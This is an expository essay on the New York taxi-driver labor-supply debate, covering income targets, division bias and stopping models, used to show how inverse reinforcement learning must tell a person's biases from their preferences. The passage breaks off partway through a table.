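# Telling biases from preferences in observed behavior: the taxi-driver evidence and inverse reinforcement learning

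## What a taxi driver's stopping time can tell an observer

People's behavior depends partly on what they want and partly on how well they pursue it. Someone who passes up a chance to earn more may prefer leisure, or may have miscalculated. Anyone inferring a person's preferences from their behavior has to decide which regularities express a preference and which are errors. Economists have worked on this for decades. Since about 2000, computer scientists have too, under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring what a person values from a record of their choices, given some assumption about how they choose. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and treat them as two approaches to one problem. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers estimated travelers' route preferences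 from 110 million trips and used the estimates to recommend better routes.

Taxi drivers' working hours have divided economists since 1997, when Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that New York cabdrivers worked shorter hours on days when driving paid better, as if they went home on reaching a daily income target. Taxi drivers are useful to study because, unlike most employees, they can stop work when they like. Their hourly earnings also vary from day to day, which *Loss Aversion and Labor Supply* (Goette, Huffman and Fehr, 2004) attributes to shifts in demand caused by events such as rain or a conference. An observer can therefore watch the same driver choose how long to work at several rates of pay.

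### Two days, $150 each

On a slow Monday, a hypothetical driver earns $15 an hour and stops after 10 hours with $150. On Tuesday fares come faster, and the driver earns $20 an hour and stops after 7.5 hours, again with $150.

The wage elasticity is the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by one percent. If a driver earns w per hour and always stops at the same sum I, the hours worked are H = I/w. Then ln H = ln I − ln w, so the elasticity is −1 whatever the sum. For the two days, it is ln(7.5/10) ÷ ln(20/15) = −1.

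Economists' standard model of labor supply predicts the opposite sign for a temporary rise in pay. In that model the driver weighs income against effort over many days, and no target matters. One good day hardly changes lifetime wealth, so a dollar earned on Tuesday is worth as much as a dollar earned on Monday, and it makes sense to drive long when an hour pays $20 and to rest when it pays $15. This driver did the reverse, at a price. The two shifts took 17.5 hours and brought in $300. Had the driver exchanged them, working 7.5 hours on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, the same 17.5 hours would have brought in $312.50. (The driver cannot know on Monday what Tuesday will pay, but may well know that $15 is a poor rate.)

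Suppose the driver now hands the schedule to an automated assistant that has seen only these two days. Whether the assistant should swap the shifts depends on why the driver stopped at $150, and at least four explanations fit what it has seen.

### Four reasons to stop at $150

The driver may feel anything short of $150 as a loss. The sum is then a reference point, the level against which an outcome feels like a gain or a loss, and the driver is loss-averse: a shortfall weighs more than an equal surplus. Goette and colleagues put the value of a day's work in one line, which without windfalls comes to

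V = v(wh − r) − g(h)

where w is hourly earnings, h is hours, r is the target and g(h) is the cost of the effort. Plotted against earnings above or below the target, v is a line with a bend at zero, steep on the left, where the driver is still short, and shallower on the right. Let its slope be 1 above the target and λ below it, with λ greater than 1. (Goette and colleagues also let the line flatten with distance from the target, a refinement that the example can do without.)

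With λ = 2, an hour's driving on Monday counts for $30 until the driver has earned $150, and for $15 after that. On Tuesday it counts for $40 and then $20. If the effort of driving another hour counts as a loss of $22 after 7.5 hours and $28 after ten, rising at a constant rate from the start of the shift, the driver stops at $150 on both days. If an hour's driving instead counted for $15 throughout Monday and $20 throughout Tuesday, and the effort were the same, the driver would stop after about 4.6 hours on Monday and 6.7 on Tuesday. The driver would then work longer on the better day, as the standard model predicts.

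An assistant that accepted this explanation would leave the shifts alone. The exchange would earn the driver $12.50 more for the same total effort, but leave them worse off by their own standards. Monday would end $37.50 short, which counts double, and Tuesday $50 over, so the sum is −75 + 50 = −25.

The driver may instead not mind a shortfall at all, and stop at $150 because the rule is easy to follow. The driver only has to check the running total, and doesn't have to guess what the rest of the week will pay. In the terms of *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006), this driver has only consumption utility, the value of income and leisure in themselves, and no gain-loss utility, the added value of being above or below the reference point. In this case the assistant should exchange the shifts. The driver gains $12.50 and gives up nothing, since the rule's only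 advantage was to save some thinking, which the assistant can do instead.

A third driver uses the target to keep from quitting early. After five hours in traffic, going home is tempting, and a rule not to stop before $150 is harder to break than a vague plan to make up the money later in the week. Koch and Nafziger (2016), in *Goals and bracketing under mental accounting*, develop a theory in which people set such goals to deal with problems of self-control. Some field evidence comes from Kenya, where Dupas and Robinson (2013), in *Daily Needs, Income Targets and Labor Supply*, collected data on 257 bicycle-taxi drivers and found that many treated the day's cash need as the day's target. They conjecture that the target works as a commitment device in a physically demanding job. A later paper from the same project, *The daily grind*, reports that drivers became more likely to quit once they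 had earned the day's need, although the needs were not binding subsistence requirements, so the drivers could have stopped earlier without going hungry. This fits a self-imposed rule, but it also fits drivers experiencing a shortfall as a loss.

Dupas and Robinson estimate that the Kenyan drivers would earn 5 percent more by working a set number of hours each day instead of working toward a target. The invented driver would earn $306.25 from two shifts of 8.75 hours. An assistant with authority over the schedule could impose those shifts, or the exchanged ones, and keep the driver from quitting early while losing less income than the target does. An assistant that could only give advice should be more careful, because if it talked the driver out of the target and put nothing in its place, the driver might go home after five hours on both days.

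Finally, there may be no target. Tuesday's fares may have come one straight after another, so that 7.5 hours tired the driver as much as ten slow hours on Monday. Farber (2005), in *Is tomorrow another day?*, found that New York drivers' decisions to stop depended mainly on the hours they had already worked, and that the day's income had little effect. Or the driver may have expected poor fares. The continuation value, which is what a driver expects to gain by working on given beliefs about later fares, can fall just when the day's total jumps. For example, a long, well-paid trip out of Manhattan can leave the driver in a district with few passengers. Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, thought that good hours would have to predict bad ones to an implausible degree for this to explain strongly negative elasticities. Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025),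 in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, disagree. Using data on nearly 28 million New York trips, they argue that forward-looking drivers with no target would produce records that look like targeting.

If they are right about this driver, the two equal totals are a coincidence and the assistant has nothing to correct. Working ten hours on Tuesday would mean 2.5 more hours of driving while exhausted or on empty streets, and the driver would not earn the extra $50 calculated above.

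### The driver in the terms of inverse reinforcement learning

A policy is a rule, possibly probabilistic, for what a person does in each situation. The driver's might be "drive on below $150, stop at $150". The observer can see at least part of the policy, from two days of driving, and wants to infer the reward function, which assigns a number to how much the person values each action in each situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the word "planner" for the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy.

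The loss-averse driver and the rule-follower share a policy on these two days. The loss-averse driver has a reward function with a bend and a planner that maximizes reward each day, while the rule-follower has a reward function without a bend and a planner that stops at $150 regardless of reward. This problem is general. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any policy when paired with a suitable planner.

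IRL methods therefore have to assume something about the planner. They often assume that people are noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational), meaning they choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. If stopping at $150 is worth one unit more than driving on, a noisily rational driver stops there 73 percent of the time. If it is worth three units more, the driver stops there 95 percent of the time. An observer who makes this assumption infers values from how often the driver takes each action, and concludes that a driver who stops at $150 nearly every day must value stopping there much more than driving on.

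That is roughly right for the loss-averse driver but wrong for the rule-follower. More days of observation make the observer surer of the wrong answer, because the error is the same every day and does not average out. The model is then misspecified, meaning that its assumptions about the person are false. Some researchers try to estimate people's errors along with their rewards, but the attempts that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews all assume that the person's policy is fixed over time. A new driver who is still learning what a good day looks like would violate that assumption.

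A quantity is identified when the data and the stated assumptions pin it down, so that no other value would fit equally well. The two days pin down the ratio of hours to pay, −1 in logs. They do not pin down λ, even for an observer who knows somehow that the driver is loss-averse:

- On Tuesday the driver turned down a further hour worth $20, so by then effort cost at least $20 an hour.
- Effort costs no less after ten hours than after 7.5, yet on Monday the driver kept going to the tenth hour for 15λ an hour.
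- So 15λ is at least 20, and λ is at least 4/3. Values of 1.5, 2 and 10 all fit.

Exchanging the shifts adds 50 and subtracts 37.5λ, which leaves the driver worse off for every λ above 4/3, so the assistant doesn't need the exact value of λ. It does need to know whether λ belongs in the reward function at all, which it cannot tell from the two days.

Observing more days helps only if the observer can predict the driver's earnings target beforehand. Otherwise, if the driver stops at $180 on Wednesday, the observer can always set that day's target at $180. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, prove that a model with reference points can fit virtually any choices unless the data allow an analyst to predict those points. A similar problem arises without targets. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show that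 under one simple model of a fixed bias in how people perceive outcomes, actions alone cannot distinguish a biased person from an unbiased person in a different environment.

### Whether there is a target, and whether it is a mistake

People arguing about taxi drivers often fail to separate whether the drivers' behavior depends on a target from whether such dependence is a preference or an error. Kőszegi and Rabin noted both questions in 2006, writing that Camerer's group and Farber disagreed strongly about the extent of the behavior and "whether it is irrational".

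Further observation can help show whether the driver has a target. Suppose the driver is outside a busy station at rush hour, still fresh, with $150 already earned. A driver with a firm $150 rule would go home, while one who had no target and had merely expected poor fares on Tuesday would keep working. Real records are much less tidy and can mislead. In *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026) ran a taxi-style analysis on past sales of a Stockholm street paper and found a large negative elasticity, the usual sign of a target. But when they gave randomly chosen sellers a 25 percent bonus, those sellers sold more.

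Stopping times are less useful for judging whether a target is a mistake. On a day that pays $40 an hour, the loss-averse driver reaches $150 after 3.75 hours, is hardly tired, and keeps working because another hour is still worth $40. The rule-follower stops at the target and goes home. An observer could therefore tell the two apart on an unusual enough day. But a rule-follower who makes an exception for very good days could work the same hours as the loss-averse driver, and exchanging Monday's and Tuesday's shifts would still help the rule-follower and hurt the loss-averse driver. For the driver who uses the target to keep from quitting, neither "mistake" nor "preference" describes it well. That driver does not value $150 for its own sake, but would lose something if a well-meaning assistant treated the target as a mistake and removed it.

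Economists who accept that drivers have earnings targets disagree about whether targeting is irrational. In a 2008 paper that Blow and Crawford quote, Farber called it "clearly nonoptimal from a neoclassical perspective", because drivers with a target quit early when money is easy to make. Blow and Crawford reply that a person can rank gains and losses as consistently as amounts of money, so caring about a reference point is not in itself irrational. They say the irrational part is narrow bracketing, which means deciding each day separately when the days could be planned together.

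For the invented driver, whether exchanging the shifts is a loss or a gain depends on the bracket. If the loss-averse driver judges each day separately, the exchange is a loss of 25. If the same driver, with the same λ, has a single target of $300 for the two days, the exchange brings in $312.50, a gain of 12.50 with no shortfall. An assistant that respects the daily bracket leaves the shifts as they are, and one that treats the bracket as an error exchanges them. Either way, the assistant relies on a normative assumption about what counts as a preference or an error, which an observer cannot infer from the driver's behavior.

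## Measuring how hours respond to hourly earnings

To find out whether real drivers behave like the invented one, an economist can start by estimating, over many shifts, how much hours rise or fall when hourly earnings go up. Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) estimated this slope in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* from trip sheets, the forms on which drivers wrote down by hand the time and fare of each trip. They had three batches of trip sheets, one called TRIP and two named after the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC).

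They counted a shift's hours from the first pickup to the last drop-off, and divided the day's fares by those hours to get hourly earnings. They then fitted

ln H = a + β ln W + controls + error

where H is hours, W is hourly earnings and β is the wage elasticity. The controls covered weather, weekday or weekend, and day or night shift, so that what remained was mostly the luck of the day. Earnings in their data were correlated within a day but not between days. A good morning therefore promised a good afternoon and meant nothing for tomorrow, and the standard model predicts a positive β.

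| Sample | Dates | Trip sheets | Drivers | β | β with driver fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIP | April 24 – May 14, 1994 | 70 | 13 | −0.411 | −0.186 |
| TLC1 | October 29 – November 5, 1990 | 1,044 | 484 | −0.501 | −0.618 |
| TLC2 | November 1 – 3, 1988 | 712 | 712 | −0.355 | not possible |

Driver fixed effects give each driver a separate intercept, so the regression compares a driver's good days with the same driver's bad days. Without them, β also reflects differences between drivers. Drivers who are quick at finding passengers might also prefer short shifts, and the slope would then be negative even if nobody changed their hours. Fixed effects can't rule this out in TLC2, which has only one sheet per driver. In the other two samples, the fixed-effects estimates depend on the drivers with more than one shift, 8 in TRIP and 234 in TLC1.

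A driver who stopped after earning the same amount every day would have a β of −1. A driver with a β of −0.5 works about 5 percent less on a day that pays 10 percent more per hour, and earns about 5 percent more that day. Camerer and colleagues therefore described the daily target as "loose."

### How recording errors create a false slope

Suppose a driver works nine hours every night at $20 an hour and earns $180. One night the driver records the last drop-off an hour late, so the sheet shows ten hours at $18 an hour. Another night the driver records it an hour early, so the sheet shows eight hours at $22.50 an hour. The driver's actual hours and hourly earnings were the same on both nights, but the two sheets give an elasticity of ln(10/8) ÷ ln(18/22.5) = −1.

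Economists call this division bias. It arises because hours appear on both sides of the regression, once as the thing to explain and once as the divisor in hourly earnings. Borjas (1980), in *The Relationship Between Wages and Weekly Hours of Work*, worked out its size. If e is the random error in recorded log hours, the sheets show ln H + e for hours and ln W − e for hourly earnings. In a large sample with no other variables, the estimated slope then approaches

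(β σ_W² − σ_e²) ÷ (σ_W² + σ_e²)

where σ_W² is the variance of true log hourly earnings and σ_e² is the variance of the error. This is a weighted average of the true elasticity and −1, and the weight on −1 is the error's share of the variance in recorded earnings.

Suppose drivers do not respond to pay at all, so β is 0. Suppose also that true log hourly earnings have a standard deviation of 0.18 and that the error in recorded log hours has a standard deviation of 0.10, or about 54 minutes on a nine-hour shift. The estimated slope is then −0.0100 ÷ (0.0324 + 0.0100), or about −0.24. If the true elasticity were 0.5, the same error would lower the estimate to about 0.15.

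Errors of that size could account for TRIP's −0.186 and for a good part of TLC2's −0.355, but explaining TLC1's estimate would require larger errors. To turn a true elasticity of zero into −0.5, the error has to vary as much as hourly earnings do. With these figures, that is a standard deviation of over an hour and a half on a nine-hour shift. Bad handwriting probably doesn't cause errors that large, though unrecorded breaks might contribute. The sheets also left out tips, which adds noise to earnings but not to hours and so pulls the slope toward zero.

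Borjas had found the bias in a 1971 survey of American men. The elasticity of weekly hours was +0.066 among men who reported an hourly wage, which required no division, and −0.104 among those who reported weekly earnings. The groups differed in other ways, so Borjas also tried dividing everyone's usual earnings by last week's hours instead of their usual hours. This changed the elasticity of usual hours from −0.038 to +0.016. These elasticities are all small, and the positive ones are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but changing the divisor removed a significant negative slope.

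### Other drivers' earnings as an instrument

Camerer and colleagues corrected for division bias with an instrument, a variable that moves with a driver's true hourly earnings but is unrelated to the errors on that driver's sheet. They used the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of other drivers' hourly earnings on the same date. After predicting each driver's hourly earnings from those percentiles, they related the driver's hours to the prediction instead of the recorded figure. If a driver writes down the wrong finishing time, the mistake still affects the recorded hours but not the predicted earnings, which are based on what other drivers earned.

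If recording errors had produced the negative slopes, this correction should have raised the estimates, but it lowered them in the two larger samples. TLC1's elasticity became −1.313, or −0.926 with driver fixed effects, and TLC2's became −0.975. TRIP's was −0.319, or 0.005 with fixed effects, and neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. Camerer and colleagues had reported elasticities between −0.5 and −1 in all three samples in their 1996 working paper, but in the published abstract they claimed significantly negative elasticities in two.

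The correction handles accidental recording errors well, but it needs many drivers on each date, and preferably many dates. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, calls it sensible but doubts that TRIP had enough other drivers. TRIP has 70 sheets over 21 days, or three to four a day, so the percentiles are often based on only two or three drivers. TLC1 and TLC2 have plenty of drivers but very few dates. Since the instrument varies mainly between dates, TLC2's estimate of −0.975 comes largely from comparing three days in November 1988 and is less well supported than its 712 sheets suggest.

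With so few dates, one unusual day can affect the estimates. In the debate over Farber's 2005 paper, critics of the 1997 estimates suggested that drivers may share reasons for working less on a given day. Arellano (2003), in *Comments on "Is Tomorrow Another Day?"*, credits the point to the economist Gerald Oettinger. When many drivers stay home or stop early, the cabs still on the street fill up faster and earn more per hour. High pay then coincides with short shifts without causing them.

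Halloween, for instance, fell on one of TLC1's eight days. Suppose every driver wanted to be home an hour early that evening, so shifts shrank from nine hours to eight, and having fewer cabs on the road raised hourly earnings from $20 to $22. Comparing that day with an ordinary one gives an elasticity of ln(8/9) ÷ ln(22/20) = −1.24, even though no driver has an income target. Using other drivers' earnings as an instrument does not correct this, because those earnings rose that evening for the same reason.

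A strict income target cannot produce a slope steeper than −1, because a steeper slope means the driver takes home less money on better-paid days. Such a slope can arise if drivers tend to want to stop early on the same days. The TLC1 estimate is −1.313, but it is too imprecise to rule out −1.

We can't tell from the old sheets how much of this went on in 1988 and 1990. Camerer and colleagues controlled for the weather, an obvious candidate, but they could not control for each date separately because that would have removed nearly all the variation in the instrument. Later records suggest that the concern is serious. In Farber's data for 2009 to 2013, an elasticity estimated with a similar instrument rises from 0.23 to 0.57 once the regression accounts for the day of the week, the calendar week, the year, a fare increase and major holidays. We would expect this increase if dates that drivers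 treat alike had been biasing the estimate downward.

Buchholz and colleagues ran both specifications on trips from 2012. The 1997 specification, with its instruments and controls, gave an elasticity of −0.680. Farber's, which used other drivers' mean earnings as the instrument, finer controls for dates and shifts, and driver fixed effects, gave +0.516. The sign for that year's trips therefore depends on the specification, and the 1997 result was not caused by bad handwriting on the trip sheets. As Arellano notes, Farber had already found negative elasticities in 2005 by applying the 1997 method to a new set of trip sheets. Both sides accept that the method gives negative estimates, but they disagree about what those estimates measure.

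### New drivers, old drivers and owners

Camerer and colleagues also divided the drivers by experience. Elasticities for the less experienced drivers averaged about −1 and were negative in all three samples. In two samples, they were significantly lower than those for experienced drivers. In the abstract, Camerer and colleagues attribute the income target to cabdrivers, "at least inexperienced ones".

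Shared shocks explain this split less easily than they explain the overall slope. Experienced and inexperienced drivers worked on the same dates, so a holiday or a big game should bias both groups' elasticities, unless it affects new drivers' plans much more. But the samples were small even before they were split by experience, and the pattern was not statistically significant in the third sample.

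If the difference between new and experienced drivers is real, it has two possible explanations. Drivers may learn that stopping early on good days is a poor way to make money, or those who stop early may earn less and leave the trade, so that few of them become experienced. The trip sheets cover at most three weeks per driver, which is too short to distinguish learning from departure. Farber later found signs of both in five years of records.

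Camerer and colleagues also compared drivers by how they paid for their cabs. Some rented from a fleet for a single 12-hour shift, others leased by the week or month, and others owned the cab and its medallion, the city's permit to operate it. Elasticities were around −0.9 for owners and for drivers on the longer leases. For fleet drivers, the elasticity was closer to zero and not distinguishable from it.

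The 12-hour limit on fleet shifts may explain part of that difference. A fleet driver with a $150 target who makes $12 an hour would need 12.5 hours to reach it, but has to hand the cab over after 12. The limit flattens the slope by cutting off the longest shifts, which fall on the worst-paid days. Fleet drivers could therefore follow their targets as closely as owners do and still show a smaller response.

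### Explanations without a target

A driver short of cash might work until the rent and the lease fee are covered, whatever the day pays per hour. Such a driver has a daily target out of necessity, and would spread work across days like anyone else if a bank would lend. Camerer and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at drivers who owned their medallions. A medallion was worth more than $100,000 at the time and could secure a loan, yet owners' elasticities were about as negative as those of drivers on long leases. Fleet drivers, who had to pay a fee for every shift, showed the weakest response, although a shortage of cash should have given them the strongest. This is fairly good evidence against the cash-shortage explanation, though the 12-hour cap and the likelihood that some owners had already borrowed to buy their medallions weaken it a little.

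The argument that drivers' breaks don't distort the results looks weaker now than it did in 1997. If a driver spends two hours of a slow afternoon in a diner, the trip sheet makes it look as if the driver worked two extra hours at low pay. Camerer and colleagues said that leaving out gaps of more than 30 minutes between fares gave similar results, but they didn't publish the figures.

When Buchholz and colleagues removed waiting time beyond 30 minutes from the 2012 shifts, the estimate from the 1997 specification went from −0.680 to −0.365. When they removed waiting time beyond 10 minutes, it became +0.047. They think drivers rest more as a shift goes on, which lowers average hourly earnings on long shifts. Drivers go longer between fares late in a shift, but they don't travel noticeably farther to find the next one until about the ninth hour, which fits resting better than unsuccessful searching.

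The ten-minute figure is hard to interpret, though. On a slow day, a driver can search for a passenger for much longer than ten minutes without resting. Leaving that time out shortens slow shifts more than busy ones, which raises the estimated elasticity even if nobody took a break. The exception is a driver who goes home with exactly $150 every day, whose slope stays at −1 under any definition of hours because hourly earnings are still $150 divided by those hours. The large movement in the 2012 estimate is therefore evidence against strict targeting that year, but it may still be consistent with a looser target.

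Buchholz and colleagues add that the instrument cannot fully remove the bias from breaks, since drivers still tend to rest more on longer shifts even on well-paid dates. This seems too strong for one driver's breaks, which do not affect other drivers' earnings. The problem of shared shocks would return, however, if drivers in general worked longer on some dates for reasons unrelated to demand. Everyone's average earnings would then fall on the same dates, and the instrument would not remove the bias.

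Camerer and colleagues had less evidence against the idea that busy, well-paid hours tire a driver sooner than slow ones. They relied on a survey of fleet managers, most of whom thought that looking for fares on a slow day was more tiring. The managers' opinion has some value because they see many drivers, but the survey didn't measure how much effort a busy hour takes or how that effort builds up over a shift.

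The samples also contain only days on which people drove. A driver might be eager to work on some days and reluctant on others. On eager days, the driver would work a long shift whatever the expected pay. On reluctant days, the driver would go out only if pay looked high, and would go home early. The sheets would then show short shifts at high pay and longer ones at ordinary pay, because there would be no sheets for days when the driver was reluctant and pay looked low.

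Camerer and colleagues replied that most drivers worked a fixed schedule of shifts and faced penalties for missing one. Earnings were also uncorrelated between days, so drivers couldn't use yesterday's takings to predict today's. This reply works reasonably well for surprises that drivers discover only once they are on the road, but less well for predictable dates, such as holidays, or for owners, who answered to no fleet. Arellano complained that nobody yet knew how much drivers shifted work across days, either by changing their hours or by taking whole days off. A driver who took slow days off entirely would be behaving as the standard model predicts, but no regression on completed shifts would show it.

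### What different hours would have earned

If drivers did quit early on good days, they gave up money. Camerer and colleagues estimated how much by taking the TLC1 drivers with more than one shift and redistributing each driver's total hours over the same days. Drivers would have earned 5.0 percent more on average if they had worked equal hours every day, and 10 percent more if they had set each day's hours in proportion to that day's hourly earnings.

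For the driver who earns $15 an hour on Monday and $20 an hour on Tuesday, working equal shifts would raise the two-day income from $300 to $306.25, or by 2.1 percent. An elasticity of +1 means that hours are proportional to hourly earnings, so the driver would work 7.5 of the same 17.5 hours on Monday and 10 on Tuesday. This is the same as exchanging the two original shifts, and it raises the income to $312.50, or by 4.2 percent.

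The gains from equal and proportional shifts both depend on how much pay varies. If one day pays a fraction s above the two-day average and the other pays s below it, a strict targeter gains s² ÷ (1 − s²) by changing to equal shifts and exactly twice that by changing to proportional shifts. The second gain is also twice the first in the taxi data. In this example, s is 1/7. For equal shifts to raise earnings by 5 percent, the two days would have to pay about 22 percent above and below their average.

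Recording errors also inflate these gains. The driver who always worked nine hours at $20 could not have earned more by rearranging those hours. But the two faulty sheets show ten hours at $18 and eight at $22.50, and two nine-hour shifts at those rates would bring in $364.50 instead of $360. The simulation would show a 1.25 percent gain that no change of schedule could produce. The instrument corrects the estimated elasticity but not this calculation, so some of the 5.0 percent probably comes from recording errors.

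In the simulation, each added hour also earns the day's average rate, although Buchholz and colleagues find that the hourly rate falls by around $2 over eight or nine hours of a shift. If every driver moved hours to the better-paying days, more cabs would compete for the same passengers and those days would pay less, though this would not happen if only one driver did it.

A driver can work equal shifts without forecasting anything, but proportional shifts require knowing what the day will pay. Monday's $15 is an average that the driver can calculate only after the last fare. The regression has the same problem because it treats that average as a wage the driver faced all day and chose hours in response to. Farber's 2005 paper attributes its disagreement with the 1997 study partly to this way of defining and measuring a daily wage. After dropping off a passenger, a driver knows the hours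 worked and the money earned so far, but has to guess what the next hour will pay.

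## Modeling the decision to stop after each fare

Farber built the 2005 analysis around that moment. Each time a passenger gets out, the driver either looks for another or goes home, so a shift of 25 fares contains 24 decisions to go on and one to stop. Farber estimated how the chance of stopping after a fare depends on the hours and income the driver has built up by then. As Crawford and Meng describe it, the model is a probit:

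P(stop) = Φ(a + β_h h + β_y y + controls)

Here h is hours so far, y is income so far, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

The driver in the earlier example earns $15 an hour on Monday and $20 an hour on Tuesday. After 7.5 hours, the driver has $112.50 on Monday and keeps going, but has $150 on Tuesday and stops. The hours are equal, so if the days are otherwise alike, income must account for the difference and β_y is positive. A driver who gets tired after eight hours, regardless of income, would have a positive β_h and a β_y of zero. The standard model predicts something close to this second pattern, since an extra $37.50 hardly changes anyone's lifetime wealth.

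This method does not require dividing income by hours to get a daily wage, so a wrongly recorded finishing time no longer pulls the estimate toward −1, although it still adds noise to h.

Farber collected new trip sheets. Parkins, in *Reference Dependence*, counts 584 sheets from 21 drivers at one cab company, starting in June 1999. That is about 28 shifts per driver, far more than most drivers had in the 1997 samples. To account for differences in expected earnings, Farber controlled for the hour of the day, the day of the week, the weather and the cab's location.

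Without driver fixed effects, income had a statistically significant effect on stopping. Once Farber added them and other controls, the effect was no longer significant, which left hours as the main predictor.

Fixed effects can make this much difference because drivers differ in both how much they earn per hour and how long they work. Suppose one driver earns $22 an hour and always goes home after eight hours, while another earns $18 an hour and always goes home after ten. After eight hours, the first has $176 and stops, and the second has $144 and keeps driving. In a regression that pools them, higher income would appear to make stopping more likely, although neither driver decides based on income. Fixed effects remove most of this false effect, but they don't remove the effect of a real income target, which shows up in comparisons between shifts by the same driver.

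### How much a missing income effect can show

An insignificant coefficient is compatible with zero and also with a range of other values. A rough calculation gives an idea of how wide that range might be with 584 shifts. Suppose that 400 of them are still going at eight hours, and that drivers stop after the next fare 15 percent of the time. Split the 400 into the half with more income than usual and the half with less. The standard error of the difference in stopping rates is then

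√(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.036

The test has an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference if the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors, or ten percentage points. The stopping rate would have to double, from 10 percent in low-income shifts to 20 percent in high-income shifts. The test would detect a four-point gap only about one time in five.

Farber used every fare in the shift, which gives more information than one fare at the eight-hour mark. But 28 shifts by one driver are less informative than 28 shifts by different drivers, and the controls absorb some of the variation in income. The calculation therefore suggests only an order of magnitude. A driver who always quit at the same sum would produce a gap far larger than ten points, so Farber's result is good evidence against strict targeting among these drivers, but much weaker evidence against a target that makes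 stopping somewhat more likely.

A linear income term also fits some income targets poorly. The chance of stopping might jump at $150 and hardly change on either side, but a single slope spreads that jump over the whole range. If the target varies from day to day, the slope flattens further. Crawford and Meng found that the drivers in Farber's sample systematically earned more from Thursday to Sunday than on other days, so one fixed target per driver was probably wrong. Later models deal with this by specifying the target explicitly.

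### What the driver expects from the next hour

β_y can be nonzero even for a driver with no target. Suppose a driver would need to earn at least $15 for another hour of driving to be worth the effort. If the driver expects to earn $18 in that hour, continuing should leave them $3 better off, while if they expect $12, it should leave them $3 worse off. The money already earned doesn't affect this comparison, because the driver keeps it either way.

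It can still predict what the driver does. Suppose that on Wednesday the driver has made $150 in six hours. The crowd from a conference has just gone, so the driver expects only $12 from the next hour and goes home. On Thursday the driver has made only $110 after six hours, but the theaters are about to close and the driver expects $18 from each of the next two hours. The driver works them, reaches $146, expects $12 from the next hour and goes home. The shifts lasted six and eight hours and paid $25 and $18.25 an hour, so the wage elasticity is ln(8/6) ÷ ln(18.25/25) = −0.91. An observer who saw only the trip sheets would probably infer that the driver had an income target of about $150.

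Now change what the driver believes and leave everything else alone. If a rich spell means a busy evening, the driver expects $18 on Wednesday and carries on with $150 in hand. If a poor spell means a dead one, the driver expects $12 on Thursday and goes home with $110. The driver's cost of effort is still $15, but the behavior is now the opposite of targeting. (Separating what people believe from what they want is a general problem for inverse reinforcement learning.)

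Beliefs also determine when a real target would be visible in a driver's choices. Suppose a loss-averse driver with λ = 2 and the same $15 cost expects to earn $12 in the next hour. That $12 counts as $24 below the target and $12 above it, so the driver continues below the target and stops above it. A driver who expects $18 continues in both cases, and the record looks the same as it would without a target. This driver's choices give evidence of loss aversion only when the expected earnings for the next hour are between $7.50 and $15.

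Looking one hour ahead may not be enough, either. Suppose each hour of work costs the driver $15. The next hour pays $12, and the hour after that is equally likely to pay $24 or $10. The driver will learn which before deciding whether to work it. A driver who keeps going loses $3 in the first hour, then gains $9 in the second if it pays $24 and goes home if it pays $10. The expected total is −3 + ½ × 9 = $1.50, so the driver should keep going even though the next hour doesn't cover its cost. A driver who had to commit to both hours would expect to lose $1. The difference of $2.50 is the value of being free to quit later, which economists call option value.

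Crawford and Meng leave option value out of their model, partly because they think it reasonable that drivers ignore it. They also assume that one hour's earnings do not help predict the next, so expected pay follows a fixed schedule through the day, whatever the driver has earned so far. If drivers revise their expectations after a good or bad spell, the model leaves out the mechanism that makes the driver with no target look like a target earner.

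### Whether a good hour promises another

Researchers have reached three different conclusions about how earnings move within a day.

| Records | Pattern within the day | What a driver with no target should do after a rich spell |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and colleagues | Positive correlation of about 0.49 | Keep driving |
| Farber | Weak and statistically insignificant relationship | Much the same as after a poor spell |
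| Buchholz and colleagues | High-paying trips out of Manhattan lead to poor hours | Stop sooner |

The argument made by Camerer's group depends on a positive correlation between earlier and later earnings, because that correlation makes a negative elasticity hard to explain without something like a target. Farber's argument depends on the correlation being weak. If past income doesn't predict future income, then under the standard model income should hardly affect stopping, which is roughly what Farber found. If earnings in Farber's data had been strongly correlated, the standard model would have predicted that high income makes drivers less likely to stop. A coefficient near zero could then have meant that a target was canceling the incentive to continue.

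The first two findings conflict less than they seem to, because averaging earnings across drivers removes some of their individual luck and raises the correlation between hours. Suppose a driver's hourly earnings are the sum of a part that all drivers share and that stays the same all day, and the driver's own luck in that hour, which has nine times the variance. For one driver, the correlation between hours is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. For the average of nine drivers, the variance of luck falls to a ninth, so the correlation is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5.

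The two studies also measured responses to different things. The 1997 instrument used other drivers' earnings, so it captured the common part, which lasts. Farber's y is the driver's own income, which in this example is mostly luck. A driver with no target should respond to the common part and more or less ignore their own income. Farber's null result therefore doesn't by itself explain away the negative elasticities of 1997, and those elasticities don't show that drivers respond to their own running total.

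Drivers may also know more than either correlation suggests. Farber judged hourly earnings too variable and unpredictable for a model that assumes one fixed wage for the day. Crawford and Meng reply that drivers on the street may predict their earnings better than researchers can with careful econometrics. For example, a driver can see the line outside a hotel, which a trip sheet does not record.

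The pattern that Buchholz and colleagues found comes mainly from geography. They measured earnings for each "spell", the time from one drop-off to the next, including the search for a passenger. In Manhattan a spell paid about $39.40 an hour. Trips to other places paid more while they lasted, and the search that followed paid less:

| Destination | Hourly earnings on the trip, compared with Manhattan | Hourly earnings on the next spell, compared with Manhattan |
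|---|---|---|
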